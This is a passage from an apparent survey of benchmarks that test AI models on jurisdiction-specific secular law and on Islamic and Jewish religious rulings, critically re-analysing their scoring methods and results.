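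These models were from early 2025 or before, and reciting statutes from memory is a severe test, since a lawyer would look them up. But when each version of a statute has a date, a grader can distinguish an answer that used to be right from one that never was. Xu and colleagues also checked for outdated law in the other part of the test, which uses cases that China's Supreme People's Court publishes to guide other judges. They removed two of the original 256 cases because they were no longer in effect.

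### The same facts under three laws

*CrossLex*, the source of the example about the 16-year-old's online membership, tests whether models can keep the rules of different jurisdictions apart. Yang and colleagues chose 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law that arise in China, California and Germany. For each issue, they recorded the three rules and their sources, then wrote seven sets of facts, 385 in all. They used a list of forbidden words to keep the facts from revealing the jurisdiction.

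A language model, Qwen-3.6-Plus, then drafted the questions and the wrong options. Some wrong options reverse the correct conclusion, and others swap the rules of two jurisdictions. The builders removed questions with more than one defensible answer, so the test leaves out unsettled points, such as whether a child's purchase on a parent's card is void. The full set has 6,149 questions. A fifth are for testing, and most of the rest are for training.

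Each set of facts appears in three tasks:

- **Single jurisdiction:** The question names one jurisdiction, and the model picks the right conclusion for it.
- **Combination:** Each option gives a conclusion for all three jurisdictions, and the model picks the option that is right throughout.
- **Matching:** The model gets a pool of conclusions and has to assign one to each jurisdiction. It earns the mark only if all three are right.

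The table shows the percentage of questions that six of the 17 models each got right. The last three columns give the results of the matching task for each jurisdiction.

| Model | Single jurisdiction | Combination | Matching, all three | China | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 79.5 | 89.9 | 94.4 |
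| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 | 78.0 | 88.1 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 47.6 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 45.3 | 42.4 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 42.4 | 77.8 | 66.0 |

All six models do very well when the question names one jurisdiction. The percentages are consistent with 77 test questions per jurisdiction, which would mean GPT-5.6 missed one of 231 questions. Yet it matched all three conclusions to their jurisdictions less than half the time, while Claude did so for 86.9% of questions. Yang and colleagues call this a "binding gap".

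### Marking the answer and its sources together

Yang and colleagues also had the models cite the laws that support their answers, and compared these citations with a list in the key. Their Grounded Joint score, or GJ, combines the two results. For each question, it multiplies correctness, which is 1 or 0, by the F1 of the citations. The final score is the average over all N questions:

GJ = (1/N) × sum over questions of [answer correct] × F1(citations)

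Suppose a test has three questions. On question 1, the model gives the right answer and cites three provisions, two of which are among the four in the key. Its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1/2, so its F1 is 0.57. On question 2, the answer is right but none of the citations is in the key. On question 3, the answer is wrong but the citations match the key perfectly. Then

- accuracy = 2/3 = 0.67
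- average citation F1 = (0.57 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.52
- GJ = (1 × 0.57 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1)/3 = 0.19

The model looks passable on accuracy and citations separately, but it gave a right answer with at least one correct source only once. GJ multiplies the two scores for each question before averaging, so a model can't make up for wrong answers with good citations on other questions.

The GJ scores are far below the accuracy figures. When the question named one jurisdiction, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every question correctly but had a GJ of 46.1%. GPT-5.6 scored 59.8%, and GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, scored highest at 66.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average across the three tasks, at 52.1%.

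Not all of the shortfall reflects legal errors, because lawyers can often support a conclusion with more than one provision. The human reviewers checked that the sources in the key supported the conclusion, but not whether other sources would too. A model that cites a valid authority missing from the key therefore loses the same marks as one that invents an authority.

Giving models relevant laws to read raised GJ only a little. Training small models on CrossLex's training questions helped much more, and some of them caught up with much larger ones. But the builders separated training questions from test questions by sets of facts, not by legal issue. The training questions may therefore cover the same issue as a test question, with slightly different facts and the same citations in the answer key, so the gain doesn't show that a trained model would cite the right law on a new issue.

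### Legal confusion or a format problem?

GPT-5.6's average score on the matching task doesn't show that its mistakes cluster on the same questions. It got China right on 47.6% of questions, California on 46.6% and Germany on 50.7%. If its mistakes about the three had been independent, it would have got all three right on about 11% of questions (0.476 × 0.466 × 0.507). It did so on 43.7%, and it usually got all three right or all three wrong.

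Assuming the four percentages cover the same questions, GPT-5.6 got an average of 2.75 jurisdictions wrong on each question it failed, calculated as (52.4 + 53.4 + 49.3)/56.3. Claude averaged 1.33. Mixing up two countries wouldn't explain GPT-5.6's average, because a model that swaps the Chinese and German conclusions still has California right.

The citations provide a second check. Dividing a model's GJ by its accuracy gives the average F1 of its citations on the questions it got right. For GPT-5.6, that is 16.0/43.7, or 37%. Its citation F1 over all the matching questions was 18.7%, so the average on the questions it got wrong was (18.7 − 16.0)/56.3, or 5%. The next table shows the same figures for the other models.

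| Model | Jurisdictions wrong per failed question | Citation F1 when all three are right | Citation F1 otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.33 | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1.28 | 48% | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.38 | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.57 | 29% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.75 | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.81 | 53% | 5% |

Claude, Qwen, GLM and Llama cite about as well when they fail as when they succeed. Confusion between legal systems should produce this pattern, since the model finds the relevant laws but attaches a conclusion to the wrong one. When GPT-5.6 and Gemini fail, hardly any of their citations count, probably because many of these replies were empty, cut short or formatted in a way the scoring program couldn't read, much like Sonnet 4.5's explanations on *JBE-QA*. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which got 2.40 jurisdictions wrong per failed question, probably had some of both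 problems.

The way Yang and colleagues selected their questions also suggests that the format matters. Before any human reviewed a question, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it and cited sources without seeing the answer key. The question went forward only if all three models agreed and their citations matched the recorded sources. Two people with legal training then checked it independently.

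This filter removes faulty questions, but it also removes sound ones that are hard for models. Suppose the builders draft 1,000 questions and a model would get 900 of them right. If the three filtering models get mostly the same 100 wrong, the filter removes most of them, and the model scores close to 100% on the remaining questions. This may explain much of the near-perfect results on the single-jurisdiction and combination tasks, especially for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are successors of two of the filtering models.

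But the matching questions had to pass the same filter, so GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro must have agreed on every answer. Their successors still failed more than half of the questions. A change in the prompt, the required layout or the length limit would explain this more easily than such a large loss of legal knowledge. Results on the combination task support this explanation. GPT-5.6 nearly always picked the right option there, even though some of the wrong ones swap the rules of two jurisdictions.

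The published percentages allow a rough correction. They imply that GPT-5.6 had all three jurisdictions wrong on between 42.5% and 49.3% of the matching questions. With such questions excluded for both models, GPT-5.6 matched everything correctly on 76% to 86% of the rest, compared with 87% to 89% for Claude. This overstates both models' accuracy slightly, because some of the excluded failures must have been real mistakes about the law. GPT-5.6 may still mix up jurisdictions more often than Claude, but the gap is probably far smaller than 43 points. Checking the raw replies would settle the matter.

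Some models do show the binding gap, though. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right combination from a list of options 97.0% of the time, but it matched all three jurisdictions correctly on only 27.6% of the matching questions. It got California right on 77.8% of them and China on only 42.4%. Recognising the right set of conclusions is evidently much easier for it than assembling one, and users who ask questions in their own words don't supply a list of options.

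### The same problem in three cities

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested whether people in different cities get equally accurate legal information from the same model. They took 100 problems from r/legaladvice, a forum where people describe their legal troubles, and shortened each to two or three sentences. There were 25 problems each on housing, employment and family matters, and 25 on crime and traffic combined. In one, a tenant has been waiting 45 days for a deposit and wants to know how long the landlord can keep it. The researchers removed words that pointed to a particular place, then set each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

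Comparing whole bodies of law would have been difficult because each country divides its statutes differently. Comparative lawyers have long avoided this difficulty by starting from a practical problem and asking how each legal system solves it.

Three models answered each problem for each city, producing 900 answers. Each model had to answer the question, name the provision that supported its answer and summarise that provision. Curran and colleagues ran every prompt ten times and kept the most common reply. Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries. They counted a summary as a major error if it failed to describe the provision and as a minor error if it was right in most essentials.

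| City | Any error | Major error | Any error, leaving out "no law" replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 50% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 61% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 68% |

The last column accounts for replies that no written law applied. Models could give this reply, and the published error rate counts it as error-free. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave it 75 times in 300, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave it once. The published error rates are 53% for Gemini and 56% for Claude. Without the "no law" replies, Gemini's rate rises to 71% and Claude's stays at 56%. The order of the cities is the same either way.

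The differences between cities are large, but they don't directly measure bad advice. In the deposit case, a model correctly said that a Californian landlord has 21 days, but cited a subsection next to the right one. That counted as a minor error, though the tenant would have got the right answer. The major errors are more worrying. Asked about a defendant who flees before trial in Sydney, a model cited a provision about offenders who challenge the parole authority's decisions, and said it was about arrest warrants.

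Curran and colleagues suspect that models see less text about smaller jurisdictions. In the Sydney answers, the models cited Australia's federal Fair Work Act 33 times and got it wrong in 39% of cases. They cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in the state of New South Wales, 32 times and never summarised it accurately. That fits the explanation, but housing questions also had the highest error rate across the three cities combined.

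How countries organise their laws may also matter. The answers for Los Angeles drew on 37 laws, many of them from a few large Californian codes, while those for London drew on 78. The forum's users are also mostly American, and deleting words such as "DMV", an American vehicle licensing office, doesn't change the kinds of problems they bring.

The models date from late 2024, and current ones would surely do better, but the weakness with sources remains. On CrossLex's single-jurisdiction questions, GPT-5.6 got 99.6% of the conclusions right but had a citation F1 of only 60.0%. Curran and colleagues found that a model was much less likely to be wrong when it gave the same reply word for word in all ten runs, so variation between replies is a useful warning sign.

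### The same task in six countries

*Place Matters* and CrossLex hold the facts constant and change the law. A benchmark can also repeat the same kind of task across several countries, using each country's own documents. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) does this with court decisions from Ukraine, France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. Its answer key consists of labels, such as the type of court, that national registries publish with the decisions.

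The model has five tasks, which are to name the type of court, the form of the decision, the outcome, the subject area and the provisions cited. Six countries and five tasks make 30 combinations, but just 20 have data because only the Ukrainian registry supplied all five types of label. Ovcharov left out Germany because its subject field was empty.

In many cells, the answer appeared in the document itself. Decisions of France's highest court for civil and criminal cases open with its name, the Cour de cassation, and a Polish judgment has the heading *wyrok*, "judgment". Ovcharov wrote a simple program that searched the opening of each document for the name of a label. It classified the form of Dutch decisions correctly 96% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing one form. It classified the type of French court correctly 84% of the time.

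Ovcharov then masked the label names in the six cells where they leaked and retested nine models. Of the 54 scores, 39 fell significantly. On the form of Dutch decisions, Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, close to a coin toss, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost 0.1 points. Every model had scored 99% or more in that cell with the names visible, so the leak had hidden a large difference in ability.

A scoring bug also lowered Czech results in an earlier version of the benchmark. The answer key spelled *usnesení*, a procedural ruling, without its accent, so the program marked the correct spelling wrong. Fixing this raised some scores by up to 90 points, and Ovcharov withdrew the claim that models couldn't make sense of the Czech labels without examples.

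Even with clean data, the countries are hard to compare. Nearly all of the French documents in the outcome task come from the Cour de cassation, which reviews the law and not the facts. Predicting its decisions from the facts differs from predicting a trial court's. The best model scored 44.2%, and always guessing the most common outcome would have scored 32%. Both the question q and the framework f in g(q, f) change from one cell to the next, so a lower score in one country doesn't show that models know its law less well.

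### What a bare conclusion leaves out

Several of these tests check citations or the date of a statute as well as the conclusion. In *Jurisdiction-Sensitive Legal AI*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kuzma argues that scoring a legal answer by its conclusion alone is inadequate in principle, because whether the conclusion stands depends on things the score doesn't measure.

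Kuzma describes a legal answer as a structured record. Besides the conclusion, it covers the context, the sources, which source outranks which, the exceptions that could defeat the argument, who has to prove what, the procedure, the period for which the law is valid, and the language. Scoring only the conclusion throws away the rest of the record. If R is the record and c its conclusion, the score depends only on

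π(R) = c

Many different records have the same c, so nobody can work back from the conclusion to the argument.

If an answer key contains only "the minor may cancel", three models that say a Californian teenager can cancel a contract get the same mark, however they reached that answer. One might rely on the current Family Code. Another might rely on a repealed statute and happen to be right because the new one has the same rule. A third might overlook that a court has already dismissed the teenager's claim, which could leave no way to pursue it.

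Kuzma derives a rubric of fourteen criteria from the parts of the record. Each jurisdiction has its own tests for whether a part is valid, because a source that binds a court in one country may have no authority in another. A model that reaches a conclusion under California law therefore can't reuse it under German law just because the facts seem similar. It has to rebuild the argument from German sources or report that no valid argument exists.

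The tests described so far restore parts of this record. CrossLex scores the sources, *CLAW* adds the date, and the instructions in *JBE-QA* can specify which authority counts. None of them scores the burden of proof separately, although it often decides real cases.

The National Conference of Bar Examiners tells candidates that the value of an essay "depends not as much upon your conclusions" as on the quality of the analysis. That makes sense for people who will advise clients on new problems. A tenant who asks about a deposit, by contrast, mainly needs to know that the time limit is 21 days. An answer that cites the wrong subsection does little harm until the tenant has to quote it to the landlord.

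Kuzma used the framework to discuss documented failures of legal AI but did not score models with it, so it is unclear whether the rubric would rank models differently from a plain accuracy score. Scoring with the rubric would take more work, because someone who knows the jurisdiction has to judge each part of the record.

Other researchers are already building tests of this kind. *The AI Barrister Flight Simulator* stores statutes, cases and the links between them as a network, which a program uses to check a model's reasoning for consistency. Separate groups of tasks test whether the model stays within a jurisdiction and whether it gets the timing right.

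For *LexRubric* (2026), legal experts first agreed on standards for common situations, including when the answer depends on the jurisdiction and when the question leaves out legal context. They then wrote separate criteria for each question. Each criterion covers one requirement, so citing a provision, identifying its conditions and applying it to the facts earn separate marks. The model that relied on the repealed statute would lose the mark for the citation but keep the one for the conclusion.

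Separate marks also have a weakness, because a model can earn most of them and still be wrong. If a rubric has fourteen equal criteria and only one is for the conclusion, a reply that gives the teenager the wrong answer but meets every other criterion scores 93%, while under Grounded Joint it would score zero.

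## Religious rulings and the schools that disagree about them

A grader can usually work out from the country which law applies to a deposit or a contract, but not which ruling applies to a question about prayer, because neighbours who worship in the same mosque may follow different schools of Islamic law. The four main Sunni schools (each called a *madhhab* in Arabic) are the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, named after jurists of the eighth and ninth centuries.

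When a man dies abroad, his family at home may want to hold the funeral prayer for him without the body. Shafi'i and Hanbali law prescribes this prayer, while Maliki and Hanafi law doesn't. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) explains that all four schools start from the Prophet Muhammad's funeral prayer for the Najashi, the king of Abyssinia, who had died far away. Abu Hanifa and Malik held that only the Prophet had the privilege of doing this. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal held that two authentic hadiths (reports of what the Prophet said and did) establish the prayer for everyone, and that anyone who calls it a special privilege needs evidence.

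The schools agree about what happened and differ over who has to prove what. In the notation used for contracts,

- g(q, Hanafi) = g(q, Maliki) = not prescribed
- g(q, Shafi'i) = g(q, Hanbali) = prescribed

Sunni tradition accepts both rulings. A Hanafi scholar may find the Shafi'i argument weak and still think that a Shafi'i family is right to pray. This acceptance draws partly on a saying of the Prophet that a jurist who makes a sincere effort but gets it wrong still earns a reward. But it has limits. All four schools require five daily prayers, so a reply that gives the number as four is wrong whichever school the user follows.

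Some questions divide the schools further. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of praying the five daily prayers in a group. Shafi'is consider this a duty of the community, met if enough people do it. Hanbalis consider it a duty of each individual, and Malikis only recommend it.

### Rulings on worship

Atif and colleagues built FiqhQA, a test of Islamic jurisprudence (*fiqh*), from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, which sets out the schools' positions side by side. They chose 120 questions, mostly on worship but also on marriage and divorce, and recorded each school's answer in Arabic and English, for a total of 960 question-answer pairs. GPT-4o drafted the pairs from the encyclopedia's rulings, and human reviewers checked them. The test covers only the schools' established rulings and leaves out fatwas, the answers scholars give to particular people,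 because these can vary with the person's circumstances.

Six models answered the questions, with the school named each time. GPT-4o, one of the six, then graded each answer as fully right, partly right or wrong. The table shows the percentage of answers graded fully right for the best three models. Fanar is built for Arabic and English.

| Model | Maliki (English) | Hanafi (English) | Shafi'i (English) | Hanbali (English) | All English | All Arabic |
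|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 56 | 41 | 49 | 46 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34 | 50 | 36 | 42 | 41 | 26 |
| Fanar | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 | 37 | 28 |

These models are old now, and their absolute scores are a poor guide to how current ones perform. The differences between schools are more interesting. Atif and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o did best on Hanafi law because the web has more Hanafi material. They write that Gemini doesn't show this pattern, but in their figures it has a 16-point gap between Hanafi and Maliki questions, nearly as large as GPT-4o's 19.

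The answer key may also contribute. The research team knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several faulty entries, so the Hanafi answers may contain fewer mistakes than the others. Fanar's results count against this explanation, since a more accurate key should have helped Fanar too.

The drop in Arabic surprised the researchers, because the questions came from an Arabic source. Most of the drop came from answers that went from fully right to partly right. GPT-4o's share of partly right answers rose from 38% to 53%, while its share of wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%.

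Some of those partly right answers may have deserved full marks. The judge's instructions reserved the top rating for answers with the same meaning as the key, so a reply could lose marks for adding relevant information. Atif and colleagues concede that this is debatable, since scholars who issue fatwas often add context as well. A Maliki who asks about the funeral prayer and reads "not prescribed, although Shafi'is and Hanbalis do pray it" has received a correct answer with helpful context. The grading rule can change scores a lot. GPT-4o would score 84% in English instead of 46% if every partly right answer counted as right, although that would be too generous because the middle grade also includes incomplete answers and ones with errors.

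Schools also use the same terms differently. Hanafis use *wajib* for a duty one step below *fard*, the strictest kind, while the other schools generally treat the two words as equivalent. A grader comparing a model's "wajib" with the answer key's "fard" therefore has to know the school to decide whether the answers match, but the judge's instructions didn't mention this.

Human graders agreed well on a sample of the English answers (alpha 0.82) and less well on the Arabic ones (0.69). GPT-4o agreed with them almost as closely as they agreed with each other.

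FiqhQA also labels each question by whether the schools agree on it. The published scores don't use this label, so they combine both kinds of question. Even on the funeral prayer, where the schools disagree, a model that always answered "not prescribed", whatever the school, would be right half the time.

### Saying "I don't know"

According to a proverb among Muslim jurists, whoever says "I don't know" has half of knowledge. Atif and colleagues tested whether three of the models could say it when unsure. They used 12 questions for each school, for 48 answers per language, and told the models to reply "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt. They also told the models that they would go to jail if they failed to do so.

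Gemini declined 90% of the Arabic questions but only 20% of the English ones. GPT-4o answered every English question and got almost half of them wrong. A sterner prompt, in which the user also feared prison, made GPT-4o more cautious in English but reduced Fanar's English abstentions from 25% to 4%.

All these figures are rough. One answer out of 48 is 2.1%, yet the results include an error rate of 1%, and Gemini's English percentages add up to 105.

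The penalty λ for wrong answers, introduced earlier for the phone-call question, helps to weigh caution against knowledge. Under the sterner prompt in Arabic, GPT-4o abstained on 38% of questions and got 30% wrong, which leaves about 32% right or partly right. If all of those count as right, its score is

0.32 − 0.30λ

A model that always answers "I don't know" scores 0. GPT-4o scores lower than that once the penalty for a wrong ruling is slightly larger than the credit for a right one. Many believers would set the penalty much higher, since following a wrong ruling may invalidate an act of worship.

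These prompts always named the school, so the experiment tested whether models detect gaps in their own knowledge. A model that can state all four rulings on the funeral prayer but hasn't been told which school the user follows is instead missing information about the user.

### Classical texts and inheritance shares

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) covers commerce, family law and crime. An expert in Islamic law read 38 texts written across 1,200 years and drew 271 questions from them, which the team developed into a test of 718 questions. The texts come from seven schools: the four Sunni schools, the small Zahiri school, and the Zaydi and Twelver schools of Shia Islam.

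The prompt names the book, its author, the school and the period, so it fixes f very narrowly. One question concerns the *salam* contract, in which a buyer pays now for goods delivered later. According to an eleventh-century Hanafi manual, Abu Hanifa required such a contract to specify six things.

Some questions include a deliberate mistake. One wrongly refers to Abu Hanifa's eight conditions, and Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. Another describes a well-known Hanafi book as a Maliki work. When the prompt included worked examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each challenged 47 of the 51 false premises, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted 44. These questions usefully add to the tests described so far, because users sometimes get the framework wrong rather than just failing to specify it.

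GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 67.7%, which is an unweighted average over 13 kinds of task. The largest has 267 questions, which ask whether a given book discusses a given concept. The smallest has five questions, meant to test whether a model can compare schools, but the published sample stays within the Hanafi school, contrasting Abu Hanifa with his student Abu Yusuf.

Each of those five answers is worth 1.5 points of the overall score. GPT-5 rose from 65.4% to 67.7% when the prompt included worked examples, but getting three of these five right instead of one added 3.1 points. Its combined result on the other 12 tasks was slightly worse with the examples. If every question counted equally, GPT-5 would score 77%, but the large task would then dominate the score, and that task hardly separates strong models from weak ones. Llama 3.1 8B, which came last overall, scored 97.8% on it with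 examples, compared with GPT-5's 93.6%. Most of the books probably treat the concept in question, so "yes" is a safe guess.

IslamicLegalBench measures fairly well whether a model knows what is in a particular book. Although it covers seven schools, it barely measures whether a model can tell them apart.

Inheritance is the part of Islamic law that most resembles arithmetic, because the Quran fixes the shares of close relatives. A widow with children, for example, takes one eighth. QIAS 2025, a competition in which research teams work on the same data, has about 22,000 multiple-choice questions on inheritance at three levels of difficulty. Elmahjub and colleagues report that its builders derived the questions from fatwas on the website Islamweb, that specialists verified them, and that models can do very well on such structured problems.

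Even in inheritance cases, the correct shares can depend on the school. If a man leaves only his father's father and a full brother, the Hanafi school follows Abu Hanifa and gives the grandfather everything. The other three schools give each of them half. A model can therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still give a Hanafi family the wrong shares. Elmahjub and colleagues warn that data from a single source of fatwas may create a "legal monoculture". This is a reason to check which school's rules a QIAS answer follows before treating a high score as evidence that a model knows Islamic inheritance law in general.

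### Four right answers to choose from

*IslamicMMLU* has 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic on the Quran, hadith and fiqh. Abdelaal and colleagues gave them to 26 models in early 2026. The fiqh questions come from a twentieth-century work on the four schools by the Egyptian scholar al-Jaziri. According to the paper, 3,200 of them have one right answer, and the wrong options are often the rulings of other schools. Gemini 3 Flash got 89.1% of these right and GPT-3.5-turbo got 45.2%. One recurring mistake was to give the ruling of a different school from the one named in the question. Some models made a similar mistake on *CrossLex*, where they attached Chinese or German conclusions to the wrong country.

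Another 800 questions name no school and have four options, each of them right for one school. No answer is wrong, so the researchers record which school the model picks. In one example, a previously married woman wants to marry without a guardian. The options are

- valid, though the guardian may object (Hanafi)
- invalid, because the law requires a guardian (Maliki)
- invalid, because the guardian is an essential part of the contract (Shafi'i)
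- void without a guardian (Hanbali)

The model sees the options without the names of the schools. If it has no preference, Abdelaal and colleagues expect it to choose each school about 25% of the time. They measure the departure from that with the chi-squared statistic, which grows as the counts move away from an even split:

χ² = sum over schools of (observed − expected)² / expected

An even split of the 800 answers would give each school 200. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali option 35.6% of the time, or about 285 times, which alone adds (285 − 200)²/200, or about 36, to χ². The remaining 515 answers add at least 12 more, however they divide among the other three schools, so χ² is at least 48.

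Abdelaal and colleagues report that only Claude Opus 4.5, with a χ² of 16.06, shows a significant preference after correcting for testing 26 models. The corrected threshold is about 14.9. But if GPT-5.1 really gave 800 answers, it also passed that threshold easily, and it leaned much further from an even split than Claude did.

The most likely explanation is that the models answered fewer questions than the paper states. The accuracy figures also seem to be based on 795 questions rather than 3,200. Gemini 3 Flash's scores by school fit 182 right out of 203 Hanafi questions, 177 of 199 Maliki, 166 of 180 Shafi'i and 155 of 178 Hanbali, plus 28 of 35 questions that compare schools. The total is 708 out of 795, or 89.06%, exactly its published accuracy. The same totals reproduce GPT-3.5-turbo's score.

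If the researchers cut the 800 preference questions in the same proportion, each model answered about 200. GPT-5.1's χ² could then be as low as 12, which is below the threshold, and the published claims would be consistent. In that case, the test gives firm evidence of a default school for one model out of 26, rather than for several, as it would with all 800 answers. The raw counts would show whether each model answered about 200 questions or all 800.

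The models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi option 32–33% of the time. With 200 answers from each model, that could be chance. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned from texts from the Gulf, "where Hanafi jurisprudence predominates", but other schools predominate there. Saudi courts rely mainly on Hanbali law, and Qatar is also largely Hanbali. Maliki law has been influential in Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and Oman's traditional school, the Ibadi, is not one of the four. The Hanafi school is strongest in Turkey, Central Asia and South Asia. Many South Asian migrants in the Gulf are Hanafis, but they are unlikely to have written much of the region's Arabic legal literature. Training on Gulf texts should, if anything, make a model lean towards Hanbali rulings.

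The marriage question also shows why 25% may be the wrong baseline. Three of its four options treat the marriage as invalid and differ mainly in wording. A model that gave "valid" and "invalid" equal probability would choose the Hanafi option half the time, and a model that always answered "invalid" would never choose it. Neither rate would show a preference for a school itself. The models could also reply only with a letter, so one that would normally answer "it depends on your school" could not.

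### When a default is an error

A default harms users who follow one school and get another's ruling. Abdelaal and colleagues mention a Maliki who receives Hanbali answers and may adopt practices that Maliki law doesn't endorse. In that case the user's school determines f, whether or not the question mentions it.

Many Muslims have no such commitment, or don't know which school they were brought up in. On one widely held view among Sunni jurists, laypeople have no school of their own and follow that of their mufti, the scholar who answers their question. Someone who asks a Hanbali mufti about the funeral prayer may therefore act on the Hanbali ruling, and the mufti needn't first find out which school the person belongs to. Other jurists hold that people who have adopted a school should stay with it, and many jurists object to seeking out the easiest ruling.

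Religious authorities mostly refuse to let models take the mufti's place. Elmahjub and colleagues report that Nahdlatul Ulama, Indonesia's largest Muslim organisation, prohibits chatbots from issuing fatwas, and that Egypt's fatwa authority, Dar al-Ifta, warns that AI applications can't tell true content from false. Saudi Arabia's Fatwa Robot draws only on fatwas that scholars have already verified, and connects the user to a live scholar when a question goes beyond them. If a model could take the mufti's place, the first view would largely excuse its default, because a user without a school who got a Hanbali answer would have a valid ruling, and a grader with a Shafi'i answer key would have no reason to mark it wrong.

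People who visit a mufti can usually find out which school he follows, and he will probably follow the same one next week. A chatbot that replies "prescribed" doesn't indicate which school its answer comes from, and its next answer may come from a different one. Malaysian scholars whom Elmahjub and colleagues cite recommend that AI systems state which tradition they follow or present answers from several.

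### Mixing the schools

Abdelaal and colleagues treat an even spread across the four schools as the fair result, but it may be the worst result for a user who asks a series of questions. A model that picked a school at random for each question would answer five in a row from the same school in only one of every 256 conversations, on average.

The result can be *talfiq*, which means combining rulings from different schools in one act that none of them accepts as a whole. In the usual example, a man performs ablution, the ritual washing before prayer, then cuts himself and bleeds heavily, touches his wife with desire, and prays without washing again. The schools disagree about what broke his ablution, but they all consider the prayer invalid.

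| School | Does heavy bleeding break the ablution? | Does the touch break it? | Is the prayer valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | Yes | No | No |
| Maliki | No | Yes | No |
| Shafi'i | No | Yes | No |
| Hanbali | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose he asks a chatbot whether bleeding breaks the ablution, and it gives the Maliki and Shafi'i answer, "no". He then asks about the touch, and it gives the Hanafi answer, "no". Each reply is right for at least one school, but if he relies on both, he prays without a valid ablution under all four.

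A score that treats the questions separately can't detect this. Under the "right anywhere" rule, each reply gets 1 and the model scores 100%. To catch the problem, a test has to look for one school under which both answers are right:

joint score = largest value over f of s(a₁, f) × s(a₂, f)

The product is 0 × 1 for the Hanafi school, 1 × 0 for the Maliki and Shafi'i schools, and 0 × 0 for the Hanbali school, so the joint score is 0. Neither FiqhQA nor IslamicMMLU has a score of this kind. Every FiqhQA question names a school, so a model that answers correctly can't mislead anyone in this way. The risk arises when users don't name a school. IslamicMMLU's 800 preference questions don't name one either, but their results are only a tally of choices on separate topics.

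Building such a test would take an expert, because not every mixture is talfiq. Someone who follows Maliki rules on fasting and Hanafi rules on funerals hasn't combined them in one act. Many jurists have ruled out talfiq, others allow it within limits, and drafters of twentieth-century family codes in several Muslim countries used it deliberately. A joint score of 0 therefore means that no single school supports the advice, but whether that makes it bad advice is a further legal question.

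### Jewish law

Authorities in Jewish law, or halacha, disagree on many points and communities follow different customs, though they aren't divided into four recognised schools. The available tests of AI models on halacha are small and informal. In *AI for Halacha* (2026), Mann, a rabbi who answers questions from the public for a Jerusalem institute, describes asking three models which blessings to say over seven foods. All three were right about the foods with one correct answer. Where authorities disagree, the models gave different answers, and some were more accurate than others. Seven foods are too few to prove much, but the result is what one would expect if each model followed one authority without indicating which.

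Mann also describes a more serious version of the mistake, in which a model interprets one source correctly and bases its answer on it but misses that most authorities disagree. Checking the citation wouldn't reveal the problem, because the source exists and supports the answer.

Mann says that someone who has merely forgotten a clearly established law has always been free to ask a knowledgeable friend, and in future might ask a reliable AI. But he says a new problem, or one with conflicting considerations or personal sensitivities, needs a *p'sak*, a ruling by a human scholar. An answer key can cover the first kind of question, but for the second there may be no answer to put in it until a scholar has considered the person's situation. Mann thinks current models are useful to scholars who check everything, but that it is usually "highly irresponsible" for others to rely on them.

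The blog post *LLM Semicha, Part I* describes testing models on a harder exam, which Israel's Chief Rabbinate sets for rabbis seeking ordination. On one part of one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 3 points out of 10, and a ChatGPT model and DeepSeek R1 got none. The models are old and the sample is tiny, but the mistakes are instructive. The question was about why forbidden food that will later become permitted stays forbidden when it is mixed with other food. Medieval commentators, including the Ran and Rashi, give different reasons. Claude made a binding error, with scholars instead of countries, when it credited the Ran with an explanation that sounded more like Rashi's.

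Some evidence also suggests a default source. *Study Finds Chabad Most Cited Jewish Source in AI* (2026), an article on a community news site of the Hasidic movement Chabad, describes a private foundation's study of Claude Opus 4.7. The foundation asked the model 30 common questions about Jewish life, twice each, and classified the perspectives behind each answer, giving 60 points to the main one, 30 to the second and 10 to the third. Chabad received 31.7% of the points and appeared in the answers to 22 of the 30 questions.

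A movement that came first in every answer would get 60%, so Chabad's share is large. But the questions favour it. One of them, "What is the Tanya?", asks about Chabad's own founding text. The study also examined the answers' style and sources, not whether another movement would have ruled differently. Chabad runs a very large website, and a model may follow the site's account of how to light Hanukkah candles without misleading anyone.

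### Christian teaching

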